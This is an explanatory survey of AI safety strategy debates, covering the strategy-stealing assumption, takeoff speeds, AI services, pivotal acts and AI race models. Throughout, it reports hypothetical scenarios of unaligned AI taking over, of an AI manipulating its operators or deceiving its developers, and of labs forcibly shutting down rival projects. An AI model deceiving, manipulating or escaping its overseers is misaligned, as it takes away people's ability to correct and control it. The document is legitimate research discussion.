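If careful developers do keep pace but a few unaligned systems appear anyway, Christiano argued, people would still keep most of the influence over the future. He borrowed an idea from game theory to make this argument. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any mark, ignore it, and follow that strategy from then on. Both players would then always win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

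Christiano imagined a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the resources and people control 99%. The researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that people could divide into 99 equal groups, each as good at gaining influence as the unaligned AI. By symmetry, each of the 100 players could expect 1% of the influence over the future, so people as a whole could expect 99%.

Taylor's argument works only if people can do whatever the unaligned AI does, which Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can decide how to use later. For instance, if an unaligned AI gets rich by trading shares, an aligned AI can trade the same way and pay the profits to its owner.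 The influence has to be flexible because people do not yet know what they want in the long run, which is also why MIRI wanted a stable period.

The assumption requires people to start with most of the resources, because a majority can copy a minority's way of finding allies but not the reverse. Aligned AI must be about as capable as unaligned AI, and as good at serving complicated human wishes as unaligned AI is at pursuing its own goal. An AI that was excellent at raising a company's profits but poor at keeping the owner in control would not be good enough. Dai added that people must be able to get most of what they really want by gathering influence first and deciding later how to use it, which might not be possible if time were very short.

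Christiano described many ways the assumption could fail:

- Alignment might prove too hard, or cost too much ability.
- People have to stay alive, and an unaligned AI does not need them to. It could release a plague that harms no machine.
- An AI might talk people out of their values, while people have no similar way to change the AI's.
- An unaligned AI might accept a large risk of destroying everything, which would strengthen its hand in a confrontation.
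- People who care mostly about the near future will gather less long-term influence than an AI that cares only about the distant future.

In the comments, Christiano was particularly worried that people would give their resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

Dai also saw a conflict between deferring to users and keeping pace with competing AIs. People make mistakes about their own long-term interests and cannot follow very subtle plans, so an AI that defers to them will do worse than one that pursues a goal directly with superhuman planning. Christiano answered that a user could ask for something broader than starting a car company. The user could ask the AI to make money and keep the user in control of it, or to gather influence for later use.

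Dai replied that Christiano seemed to mean narrow wishes when arguing that the AI was safe and broad ones when arguing that it was competitive. Christiano said he usually meant what a person would want on reflection. The AI would learn this from a more capable system, so it could recognize useful resources even when its user did not. He admitted that nobody had a real definition of these wishes, which is a serious gap because his reply depends on an AI being able to work them out.

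Dai thought "assumption" was a misleading name, because people would have to work to make it true. Christiano had introduced it as a premise for arguments, but agreed that the research goal could use a better name. If the goal could not be achieved, Dai saw two alternatives. Somebody could try to gain a big enough advantage to take over the world and prevent unaligned AI, or governments could coordinate to prevent it. The first is close to the plan Christiano had hoped to avoid.

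### Why the leader might not be far ahead

Taylor's argument depends on many groups having AI of similar strength. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that this was likely because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. That system would already make the economy grow almost as fast as the better one would, and would give its owners almost as much military power. The first project to build an overwhelming AI would therefore enter a world that already had many nearly overwhelming ones.

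Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Bostrom would call many of these takeoffs moderate, since the whole transition might take only a few years. Christiano did not expect a slow takeoff to be calm, because he pictured weaker AI changing almost everything before AGI arrived. He thought others pictured AGI arriving in a world much like that of 2018.

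The same reasoning weakens the argument that an AI could leap ahead through self-improvement, for example by redesigning the chips it runs on. Before such an AI existed, engineers would have used many less general systems to improve the chips, so the AI would find fewer easy gains.

Yudkowsky and others who expected a sudden jump pointed to evolution. Human brains are biologically very similar to chimpanzee brains, yet humans came to dominate the planet quickly by evolutionary standards. This suggests there may be some "secret sauce" of intelligence, as *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarizes the argument. Christiano gave it some weight, but pointed out that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for the ability to invent technology, whereas engineers will try to make every generation of AI as useful as possible.

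One reader pressed the point using the example of John von Neumann, whose brain was about the same size as an average person's but who was far better at science. Christiano thought his own answer still applied but was a bit weaker in this case, because evolution had come closer to selecting humans for technological ability.

The record of past technologies gives some support to Christiano's view. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump in years of earlier progress. Large jumps are extremely rare across technologies, and AI Impacts found no convincing argument that AI would be an exception, though it considers the question open. Yudkowsky was not persuaded. In a live response to Christiano's essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he objected even to its claim that slow takeoff means AI has large effects sooner, because people who expect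 a slow takeoff usually expect those effects further in the future.

Christiano first gave a 30% chance that takeoff would be fast by his definition, and raised this to 40–50% in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. He also worked out where the boundary between slow and fast takeoff might lie if AI could replace human workers, so that world output is AI output plus human output. Suppose AI output triples every year. Over four years, it grows from almost nothing to match human output, which doubles the total. The next year it reaches three times human output, which doubles the total again, for the first time in a single year. Takeoff would therefore be fast if AI output grew much faster than this, and slow if it grew more slowly.

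*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Tom Davidson, 2023) measured takeoff from AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. It put the chance of this taking under three years at about 50%, and under one year at about 25%.

Even in a gradual takeoff, a given lead is worth more as growth speeds up. As a rough illustration, suppose a project's strength grows in proportion to world output and the project is six months ahead of its follower. It would be about 9% stronger if output doubles every four years, and about 41% stronger if output doubles every year. Neither lead would be enough to overpower everyone else. A project could still grow much faster than the economy around it, though Christiano's argument makes that less likely.

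### Services in place of an agent

Drexler doubted that anyone needed a general-purpose agent and proposed getting the same abilities from a large collection of AI services. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, wrote a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), in which he defined a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's standard example is translation. A superb translator might need to know a great deal about chemistry, law and history, but its task ends with the translated text and gives it no reason to make long-term plans.

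The collection of services could be as general as an AGI because one of them would create new services. It could also improve very quickly. AI would gradually automate the tasks that people do in AI research, such as designing and testing algorithms, and the resulting tools would help to build better ones. In Bostrom's account, by contrast, most of the effort after the crossover comes from a system working on itself.

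Drexler thought this arrangement would be much easier to keep safe. Developers could test each part separately, limit what information it received, and have independent systems look for faults in one another's designs. People would probably let AI make split-second tactical decisions, but he expected them to keep strategic decisions for themselves, because speed matters less there and they can compare the options AI suggests.

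Drexler also disputed how much a superintelligent agent could do in such a world. Bostrom's "superpowers" are abilities that exceed those of the rest of civilization combined, so no AI could have them if everybody else had superintelligent services. Before anyone built a dangerous agent, defenders could have their services compete to design attacks and defences, build more defences than they needed, and then watch for physical threats. Drexler thought a world prepared in this way could safely contain unaligned superintelligent agents.

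He thought a single AI that took control of the world and pursued human values would be a poor alternative. In his view, people would never agree on those values or trust anyone's system to carry them out, and powerful countries would probably strike before the AI could take control.

Dai doubted that there would be time to prepare, because as soon as services became powerful enough to build strong defences, someone could use them to assemble an AGI. Shah suspected that Drexler would expect this AGI to be not much more capable than the services around it, though Shah himself thought unified agents worked better. Dai argued that, in that case, the world would not need such special defences against it. Dai guessed that Drexler expected a delay before AGI because it would need conceptual breakthroughs and the services would not. Drexler thought that somebody would probably build an AGI unless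 others actively prevented it, and that services would make building one easier.

The services themselves might also be dangerous. Dai gave the example of a planning service asked for a cure for cancer. Its plan could involve human extinction, even though the service's task ended when it produced the plan.

Other critics argued that the services would lose to integrated agents. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, argued that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He also argued that many tasks do not divide neatly. To write about Drexler's ideas, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, and he could not see how one service would understand the ideas and another write the essay. Most human tasks also draw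 on the same mental abilities, so Ngo thought it would be more efficient to give those abilities to one system that learns new tasks quickly.

Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI's advice or on how another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The separate systems could then merge into one with an open-ended goal, such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous. Shah expected services to come first, but he thought agents would later outperform them at most tasks, because systems trained on a whole task had already beaten carefully structured ones in computer vision and language.

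Four years later, Drexler wrote in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* (2023) that his general model fitted reality "quite well", although large language models were very different from what he had expected. The evidence seems more mixed. One language model can translate, write code and summarize legal documents using the same learned abilities, much as Ngo predicted. But developers still run many copies on separate, limited jobs, which is closer to Drexler's picture.

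### A lower ceiling and a longer climb

Both plans set a lower bar for each system than MIRI does, because no single system has to invent something that disarms the rest of the world. Each one has to be safe at its own level of ability, in the jobs people give it, and developers can learn from failures in weaker systems before they build stronger ones.

Competitiveness became a much harder requirement. MIRI's minimal aligned AGI could be slow and wasteful if its developers were far enough ahead, but Christiano's aligned systems have to match unaligned ones at almost everything that brings influence, including war. Elicitation also becomes harder, because people need to get nearly all of an AI's ability working for them, not just enough for a few engineering tasks. The method has to scale further, because it must keep working as aligned and unaligned AI both improve. Enough developers also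 have to adopt it that aligned AI holds most of the world's resources.

A reader of Christiano's essay argued that this could make a slow takeoff more dangerous than a fast one. In a fast takeoff, an aligned AI only has to be capable enough to stop unaligned ones from appearing, and its strongest opponents are humans. In a slow takeoff, it has to stay safe while competing with unaligned superintelligences that other people have already deployed. Christiano agreed that neither case was strictly easier.

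Yudkowsky was very sceptical that competitive alignment was possible, so building one limited AI seemed to him the easier problem. People who agreed with him added that matching unaligned AI might not be enough, because attacking could be easier than defending. Christiano thought societies could respond as they do to other dangerous technologies, by strengthening defences and using laws and treaties to limit access.

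Both sides' arguments depend heavily on the speed of takeoff. If one system can suddenly leap far ahead of the rest, having many aligned systems that were competitive the day before will not help much. If ability grows gradually, MIRI's limited AI would also have to be competitive, because slightly weaker systems would have taken most of the easy opportunities before it attempted its pivotal act.

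## 2021–2022: Whether a weak AI could end the danger

In late 2021, MIRI organized a series of written conversations between Yudkowsky and researchers who were more hopeful about AI. In September, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated whether the AI that ends the acute risk period must be dangerously powerful. Ngo, who had earlier criticized Drexler's AI services proposal, thought a weaker system might be enough. If he was right, developers could protect the world with an AI they could test, correct and switch off without risking everyone's life.

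Yudkowsky thought that any AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to perform a pivotal act, so nobody would ever find a "weak pivotal act". He repeated the argument in June 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect that AGI would kill everyone.

### Yudkowsky's argument, step by step

Together, the conversation and the list give an argument with six premises.

1. When AGI first becomes possible, only a few projects will have it. If they are sensible enough not to make it dangerously powerful, this period will last between three months and two years.
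2. After that, too many groups will have AGI, and one of them will make it powerful enough to destroy the world. An agreement among the biggest developers only postpones this, because better chips and algorithms let ever weaker groups build AGI.
3. Somebody therefore has to use an early AGI to stop all the others.
4. People cannot do this with their own abilities. If they could, they could start today.
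5. An AI that can do it is also able to kill everyone, so it is safe only if its developers have aligned it.
6. The developers have to succeed the first time they run an AI at that level, because a bad enough failure leaves nobody to try again.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI weak enough to be harmless would be too weak to stop other projects, one of which would then build an AI that kills everyone. He compared such an AI to a sponge, which is very safe but could not stop them either.

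Developers usually improve an AI by letting it act and then correcting its mistakes, but this doesn't work when they have only one try, because they cannot correct a mistake that has killed them. They would have to train the AI at safe levels of ability and hope that its good behaviour carried over to circumstances unlike those in its training. They also could not rehearse the pivotal act, because other people would notice the failed attempts.

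As in the strawberry standard, Yudkowsky accepted a high chance of disaster. He would be satisfied with a powerful AGI that performed a pivotal feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought nearly all the difficulty lay in making it less than certain that everyone would die, and that a team that managed this could probably get the chance below 5% with slightly more effort. He did not think alignment was impossible in principle, and guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

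He said that melting all the GPUs would take slightly more ability than a pivotal act requires, and that an AI built to do it would be needlessly hard to align because it would have to work in the complicated open world. He thought an AI would be easier to align for the act he kept secret, though that act was just as far outside what politicians would consider. The GPU example let him discuss how powerful an AI would need to be without defending a real plan.

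### Whether a narrow AI could do the job

Ngo's first candidate for a safer pivotal act was alignment research. An AI that made progress on alignment faster than people can might solve the problem before anyone built a more dangerous AI. Yudkowsky thought using AI for this was riskier than using it for engineering, because an AI that solved alignment would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail.

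Ngo thought AI might come to understand the world much better than people do while being much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Evolution shaped people to survive and compete for power. Each person also has to relearn what their parents knew, which Ngo thought had made people more flexible and goal-directed. An AI that trains on mathematics faces neither pressure. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, written later that month, starts by observing that AI had met several "grand challenges" with far less general ability than people had expected.

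Yudkowsky answered that it is hard to build a system that drives red cars well but cannot drive blue ones, because both take the same skill. He thought research and taking over the world also shared a skill, that of searching through a huge number of possible plans for one that produces a particular result.

They came closest to agreeing about mathematics. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that an AI could prove theorems at a superhuman level without learning to act in the world. He said that if publishing one machine-checkable proof would save everyone, he would switch to working on that immediately, but he knew of no such proof. He thought science was harder to do safely, because people have to judge the results, and the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to choose between them.

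Ngo suggested limiting an AI through its training, for example by training it only on experiments lasting a few hours or days, so that it lost track of what it was doing over a month. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a sensible precaution but doubted that it would be reliable. He recalled a language model trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens (words or parts of words) that could then handle about 4,000. By the same ratio, an AI trained on one-day experiments could keep going for more than a week.

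Another suggestion was an AI that writes plans for imaginary situations and never carries them out. Yudkowsky thought that this might be slightly safer, but that somebody could make it dangerous just by giving it the real world as its imaginary situation. Ngo then asked whether developers could train an AI to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing very powerful technology is lethal if it spends even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

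The comparison with cars shows that developers would not get a narrow AI by default, but it does not show that nobody could build one. Yudkowsky made this correction himself when Ngo overstated his view in a summary. He doubted that anyone would build one before a cruder project built a dangerous AI. So his claim that a useful AI must be dangerous depends on the time limit as well as on how intelligence works.

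### Safeguards that raise the danger level

Shah and Yudkowsky continued the argument in November. Shah agreed that an AI able to make high-impact plans was frightening, but he thought many measures that do not solve alignment still raise the level of intelligence an unaligned AI would need to cause extinction. For example, an AI that only states its plans would have to produce one so complicated that the people carrying it out do not see that it would cause extinction.

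A weak AI could safely end the acute risk period only if the ability needed to do so is below the ability at which an unaligned AI becomes lethal. Suppose, for illustration, that AI can end the danger at 100 points of ability but becomes lethal at 70. If each precaution raises the lethal level by 10 points, one or two would not be enough, but four would raise it to 110, and developers could then safely use an AI at 100. Shah thought there was a reasonable chance that such measures would be enough.

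Yudkowsky asked what a safely narrow AI would actually do to help with alignment. Shah suggested that it could label the parts of a neural network in terms people understand, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make another AI behave badly. Yudkowsky said that "AI helps with alignment" could mean three very different things:

- The AI hands over a complete method for building a safe superintelligence. This would be pivotal, but an AI able to do it could kill everyone.
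- The AI helps with literature reviews, which is safe and changes little.
- Researchers use AI in clever ways to interpret neural networks. This had always been the plan, and he did not expect it to be enough.

Shah said he meant the last of these. Yudkowsky guessed that about 5% of such ideas work, so testing 60 of his own might produce three that did. But he thought better tools for seeing inside an AI would mostly give developers stronger evidence that it was planning to kill them, without showing them how to change it. Shah took this to mean that they had a real disagreement about how hard alignment is, which being more concrete had not removed.

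Yudkowsky's quick test for modest proposals was to ask why people were not already doing the work. If literature reviews could save the world, people should be spending at least $50 million on them today. The test works well against proposals that need no AI, but less well against work that people can do only slowly or at great expense, because an AI might do so much more of it that the result changes. Faster research still does not stop a rival project, so Yudkowsky's argument also depends on whether people could slow rivals down by other means.

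### Whether governments could stop the others

Ngo suggested two ways a modest AI might help governments. It could monitor AGI projects well enough for the United States and China to work on one together, without either worrying that the other was secretly racing. Or it could produce evidence of the danger strong enough to make leaders restrict AI. Yudkowsky replied that countries would not accept monitoring strict enough to work. He also thought an AI that could find sufficiently persuasive arguments would be capable of superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst ability to try to align.

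In a later conversation with Yudkowsky about nuclear weapons, Ngo imagined a Yudkowsky of the 1930s predicting that, thirty years after the first bomb, people would be able to build one in their back yards and governments would be too incompetent to stop them. Ngo admitted he could not have refuted this at the time. But once governments knew how countries enrich uranium, they could make much better plans for controlling it. Ngo thought controlling computing power might play a similar role for AI.

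Yudkowsky replied that not every country can mine uranium, and that nuclear weapons do not produce more and more wealth until, at some unmarked point, they destroy the world. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that algorithms had become 44 times more efficient in seven years, so the computation needed for the same result halved about every 15 months. Yudkowsky accepted that governments controlling all the training chips could contain AI for that long, but only if nobody was tempted to make it more powerful and everyone knew exactly where the danger began. A fundamentally new method might later force governments to control every GPU.

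Past treaties give some support to both of them. Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the conversation, said that verification had worked for nuclear and chemical weapons. The treaty on biological weapons had no verification because the major powers did not care much about those weapons. He thought the equivalent for AI would be an unenforced statement of safety principles that everyone signed and ignored. Yudkowsky found this prediction extremely plausible.

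Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the discussion, thought Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed on two questions. One was whether AI would go quickly from harmless to frightening. The other was how easily politics, or harmless AI alone, could end the acute risk period. If governments could end that period by agreement, nobody would need an AI capable of a pivotal act, and it would no longer matter how dangerous such an AI would be.

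### Whether defence can keep up with attack

Even if nobody stops the other projects, people might survive if aligned AI could protect them from unaligned AI. Steven Byrnes examined this possibility in 2022 and mostly agreed with Yudkowsky. He thought that even an equally capable aligned AGI could not protect people from an AGI trying to kill everyone, except by drastic measures such as preventing anyone from building one. He also expected that, within years of the first dangerous AGI, a great many people would have enough computing power to run one. He guessed that a single chip might already be fast enough. Shulman replied that such a chip had far too little memory, although several connected together might be enough.

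Byrnes imagined a careful company that builds an aligned AGI a year before a careless company builds an unaligned one. If the careful company asked its AI what to do next, the AI might honestly advise the company to let it improve itself, think of every way to destroy the world and then work out defences. Byrnes expected that people careful enough to align an AI would reject such a dangerous suggestion. They would keep publishing cancer research instead, and the careless company's AI would eventually kill everyone.

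Shulman thought the leader had better options. Its AI could expand into space without violating any country's territory and build enough technology and military equipment there to neutralize later attacks. Another participant suggested giving every other developer a safe design. Byrnes answered that several developers might accept it, but the twelfth might not. If each had an independent 90% chance of accepting, all twelve would accept only about 28% of the time.

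Many of the obstacles Byrnes described were institutional. He noted that scientists had apparently created a working Covid-19 vaccine in a day, but that problems of coordination and government had kept it from helping much. Armies would also be slow to give an AI the access it would need to defend their computers. Byrnes was much less sure that a pivotal act was necessary than that people needed to find out whether it was.

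*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* sets out when people would have to strike first. Some form of attack must be easier than defending against it, or must let a more intelligent side beat one with more resources. The attacker must also be able to prepare it cheaply or in secret. Nuclear weapons are much easier to use than to defend against, but they are so expensive and difficult to make that only about nine countries have them.

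The effect of intelligence is harder to judge. In the article's example, two AIs fight with drones, and one scores 150 on some scale of intelligence while the other scores 100. People and their less capable AI systems start with most of the world's resources, so they could hold out if a few extra drones would make up for the difference. That starting advantage would not help much if the weaker side needed an impossible number of drones.

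The article concludes that the conditions for striking first probably hold. An attacker can choose whichever method is hardest to defend against, and every generation of AI may invent new methods. One reader objected that Russia could also choose among many forms of attack and still failed to overwhelm Ukraine. The article tentatively answers that countries usually want to conquer their enemies, whereas an AI might want to eliminate any future competitor.

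*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* applies similar reasoning to AGI that reliably follows human orders. If nobody performs a pivotal act, many groups will have such an AGI, and whoever attacks first will probably win. Aligning every AGI with its owner would not prevent this, because an owner may want to attack.

AI could also make defence much better. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a more recent article, notes that defenders have to secure many weak points while an attacker needs only one, and leaves open whether defensive AI can overcome this disadvantage in the most important areas. If it can, the world would depend less on agreements that are hard to reach, such as a pause. Experience with existing weapons cannot settle the question, since the worst attacks may use technology that nobody has invented yet.

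Successful defence would still need AI about as capable as the attacker's, but many systems could share the work, as in Drexler's plan.

### From a pivotal act to a defence system

Christiano objected in 2022 to planning a pivotal act at all, as did Andrew Critch in *Pivotal act intentions*. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who shared some of Christiano's dislike of the term, later proposed "AI defense system" instead. Kosoy thought "pivotal act" assumed too much and drew people into unproductive political arguments. Researchers could discuss a defense system without claiming to know which of its many possible forms was realistic. Kosoy still held that alignment research has to produce an AI capable enough to help defend the world.

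Kosoy's term drops the assumption that one AI will end the danger in one step, but the necessary work is no easier. Kosoy also doubted that developers could make this work safe by dividing it into small pieces for people to check, as Christiano hoped. A mathematician can check a formal proof line by line, but a complicated informal argument may depend on a new way of thinking that a reader has to learn from the whole argument, so someone who sees only a small piece cannot judge it.

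### How much time a successful act would buy

MIRI wanted a pivotal act to be followed by a long, stable period in which people could decide what to do next. A later argument on LessWrong casts doubt on whether such a period would follow. In its scenario, somebody called Dave launches an AI that permanently shuts down every competing project and ensures that every later AI pursues the goal its designers choose. But pressure from within the new arrangement, which the author calls "internal time pressure", forces people to launch a sovereign AI very soon afterwards.

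Most of the goals the planners are considering would turn out well, but one has a flaw that nobody has noticed. Under this goal, the AI would add up what everyone wants, after rescaling each person's preferences so that they all vary by the same amount. It would then build a successor that gradually reduced suffering and the population. People would live long, happy lives, and humanity would die out over a few dozen generations without anyone minding. The planners also appoint a Last Judge, a safeguard Yudkowsky had considered in 2004, but their method for working out what the judge would want on reflection produces someone too anxious to veto a future in which almost everyone seems happy.

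If the scenario is right, people might still face a deadline for deciding what a sovereign should aim at, even after the race is stopped. The author therefore wants people to start examining possible goals now. One reader objected that an act which does not buy ample time is not pivotal. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky's definition counts scanning fifty researchers as pivotal, even though they might still fail. The argument depends on why people would have to hurry, since an authority strong enough to stop every other project might also be able to delay its own.

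### Reducing the risk in parts

Yudkowsky's case against weak AI depends most on the premise that somebody has to stop every other project at once. Even if a powerful AI would be dangerous, that is a reason to dismiss a weak one only if anything short of a complete stop is useless. If ten modest measures each removed a fifth of the remaining risk, about 11% of the original risk would be left, although none of the ten would count as a pivotal act. Weak AI could help with all of them.

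This calculation treats the danger as a fixed amount, whereas Yudkowsky expected it to return every year as more groups became able to build AGI. If the chance of catastrophe were 20% a year, people would have about a 1% chance of surviving 20 years. Halving the yearly risk would raise that to only about 12%. People would have to keep reducing the risk faster than new projects increased it, or use the extra time to find a permanent solution. Shah expected at least some coordination to avoid the riskiest projects, which would help with both, but Yudkowsky had little hope of it.

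## 2022: The objections to planning one decisive act

Before 2022, researchers mostly argued about whether a pivotal act was necessary and how powerful the AI would have to be. In April 2022, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone has an AI that could carry it out. Paul Christiano raised further objections in June, in his reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. Some objections were to the goal of ending the danger with a single action. Others were only to an AI company taking that action, and people who raised them might want almost the same outcome as Yudkowsky.

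Critch's *Pivotal act intentions* criticizes one kind of pivotal act, in which a team with a safe AGI forcibly shuts down every other AGI project. By "forcibly" he meant violating private property or the norms of public communication, or threatening to. The team might hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data, or send tiny robots to wreck their hardware without directly hurting anyone. It might generate mass media campaigns to get competitors shut down legally, or demonstrate one of these powers and tell the others to stop "or else". Yudkowsky's example of scanning fifty researchers involves no such force, so most of Critch's criticism does not apply to it.

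### What the plan does to the company that holds it

Critch asked readers to imagine an institution that holds this plan for years. It would have to hire people who at least tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Those people would find it hard to work in good faith with other institutions, which would then stop wanting to help.

Relations inside the company suffer too. As the team grows, members know one another less well, and some leave for other employers. Colleagues may suspect that a recruit who disagrees with the usual view will betray the plan.

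Finally, if the team gets a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves. Critch expected this pressure to make the team act rashly, in ways that increase the risk of extinction.

These are predictions about how organizations behave, and Critch gave no case histories to support them. The prediction about haste matters most for MIRI's version of the plan, which relied on a long lead for safety work. A team that feels it must strike first will be tempted to act early and lose the time its lead gave it for that work.

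Critch also wanted people to stop joking about such plans. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought that an AGI company should shut down the others by force. Others told him that some company should "just melt all the chip fabs", the factories that make computer chips, and then backed away from the idea when he pressed them. He worried that remarks like these would frighten outsiders more as AI advanced.

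### The missing step

Critch had heard the case for forcible shutdown from dozens of people, and he laid it out in three steps.

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the hardware of the others.

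He accepted the first two, except that he would have written "the world allows" in the second. He did not think the third followed, because a company with an AGI does not have to use it directly against other projects. Before it builds an AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential, neutral people who had not believed them possible. Those people can then help bring in regulation, so the company would not have to do everything itself, by force, at the last minute.

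One reader doubted even the second step, arguing that a leading project with a safe AI could make people harder to kill, for example by supplying vaccines against new viruses, and could threaten to shut down any AI that attacked. But the reader later noted that a careful project might grow more slowly than careless ones and fall behind.

Another reader defended the people Critch was criticizing, saying they were picturing a world like the present one, in which most organizations are not worried about extinction from AI. Telling them that the United Nations should stop dangerous projects is no use if they have no way to make it care. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," this reader wrote, while agreeing that advocating aggressive action by one company does harm. In this reader's view, the people Critch criticized were much more pessimistic than he was about convincing governments, but had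 not made a mistake in logic.

The third step follows much more easily if one adds the premise that nobody else will act in time. So Critch showed that the argument was incomplete, but not that its conclusion was false. The remaining disagreement was about how governments respond to evidence, and he wrote little about that beyond claiming that there are many workable ways to regulate AI.

### Who should hold the off switch

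Critch did think humanity should be able to shut down a runaway AI. He supported developing ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. People might need them if an AGI leaked onto the internet or if an irresponsible country was building one unsafely. He considered this much better than bombing buildings or brainwashing people.

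He opposed AGI companies planning to build these weapons. Letting an AGI carry out or even design such an attack would be frightening, because the AGI might be deceiving its developers or have goals they do not understand. The plan would also frighten competitors, even if nobody carried it out.

He reported with relief that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to favour pivotal acts, and in June he repeated that no successful AGI company was aiming to carry one out alone. His evidence came from talking to people at these companies. It is not conclusive, because a company planning a pivotal act would have good reasons to hide it. But it suggests that the idea was more popular in the rationalist and effective altruist communities, where much early work on AI safety began, than among the people who would have had to carry it out.

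### How the plan could speed up a race

Critch expected that if a company planned to shut down its competitors, they would probably hear about the plan as staff changed jobs, and it would make them more desperate. They would have more to lose by coming second, so they would take more risks to come first. They might also fear for their physical safety, because an attack on their hardware could go wrong and injure them.

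*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modelled such a race mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

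A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The variable μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing to a rival, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The team's own AI also becomes more likely to cause a disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, which has probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, they all choose complete safety.

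Armstrong and his colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
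| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, more enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely, which supports Critch. Adding teams does too, although it can help slightly when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. The importance of skill, μ, makes a large difference. When μ is 2 instead of 1, two teams with maximum enmity and no information about capabilities take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams into joint projects. A company that planned to attack its competitors would find all three difficult.

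The model's result about information is less favorable to Critch's proposal. Teams are safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, because they cannot tell whether they are close enough to a rival for cutting corners to be worthwhile. Critch wanted companies to show their surprising abilities to influential outsiders, and competitors would probably learn about them too. But the model leaves out the benefit he hoped for, which was that governments would change the rules of the race.

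The model also leaves out the reason for a pivotal act, because its race ends when the first team builds a successful AI, and nobody can build a dangerous one afterwards. It can show how the plan might raise the risk before the first AGI, but not whether that is worse than leaving other projects running. It also takes enmity as given, whereas companies might be just as desperate to win for money or prestige.

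Fear of disaster may not slow a race down. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, modelled two players who choose when to deploy an AGI. The winner gets nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts both equally, whoever causes it. The harm from a catastrophe is the same whether a player deploys first or lets the other go first, so it doesn't affect the choice. The players therefore deploy even when they expect to lose on average, and a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which this happens. Smaller disasters that serve as warnings do not help, because the winner still gets nearly everything.

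In Tan's model, the law can stop this by making an unsafe developer liable for twice the cost that the catastrophe imposes on one player. The winner can also stop it by promising the loser a large enough share of the prize, which is the opposite of planning to shut the loser down.

The cancellation depends on each player assuming that the other will deploy anyway. Tan contrasts this with Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model of the period before a race begins, in which both players can hold back if misalignment would harm them more than moving first would benefit them.

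AI companies have raced without announcing plans for a pivotal act. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pivotal act plans are therefore at most one cause of racing, which continued after those plans were dropped.

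### The power left over afterwards

Many of the pivotal acts that Yudkowsky discussed require an AI company to gain a decisive strategic advantage and then use it for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano pointed out in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the same power would let the company "dictate a new world order".

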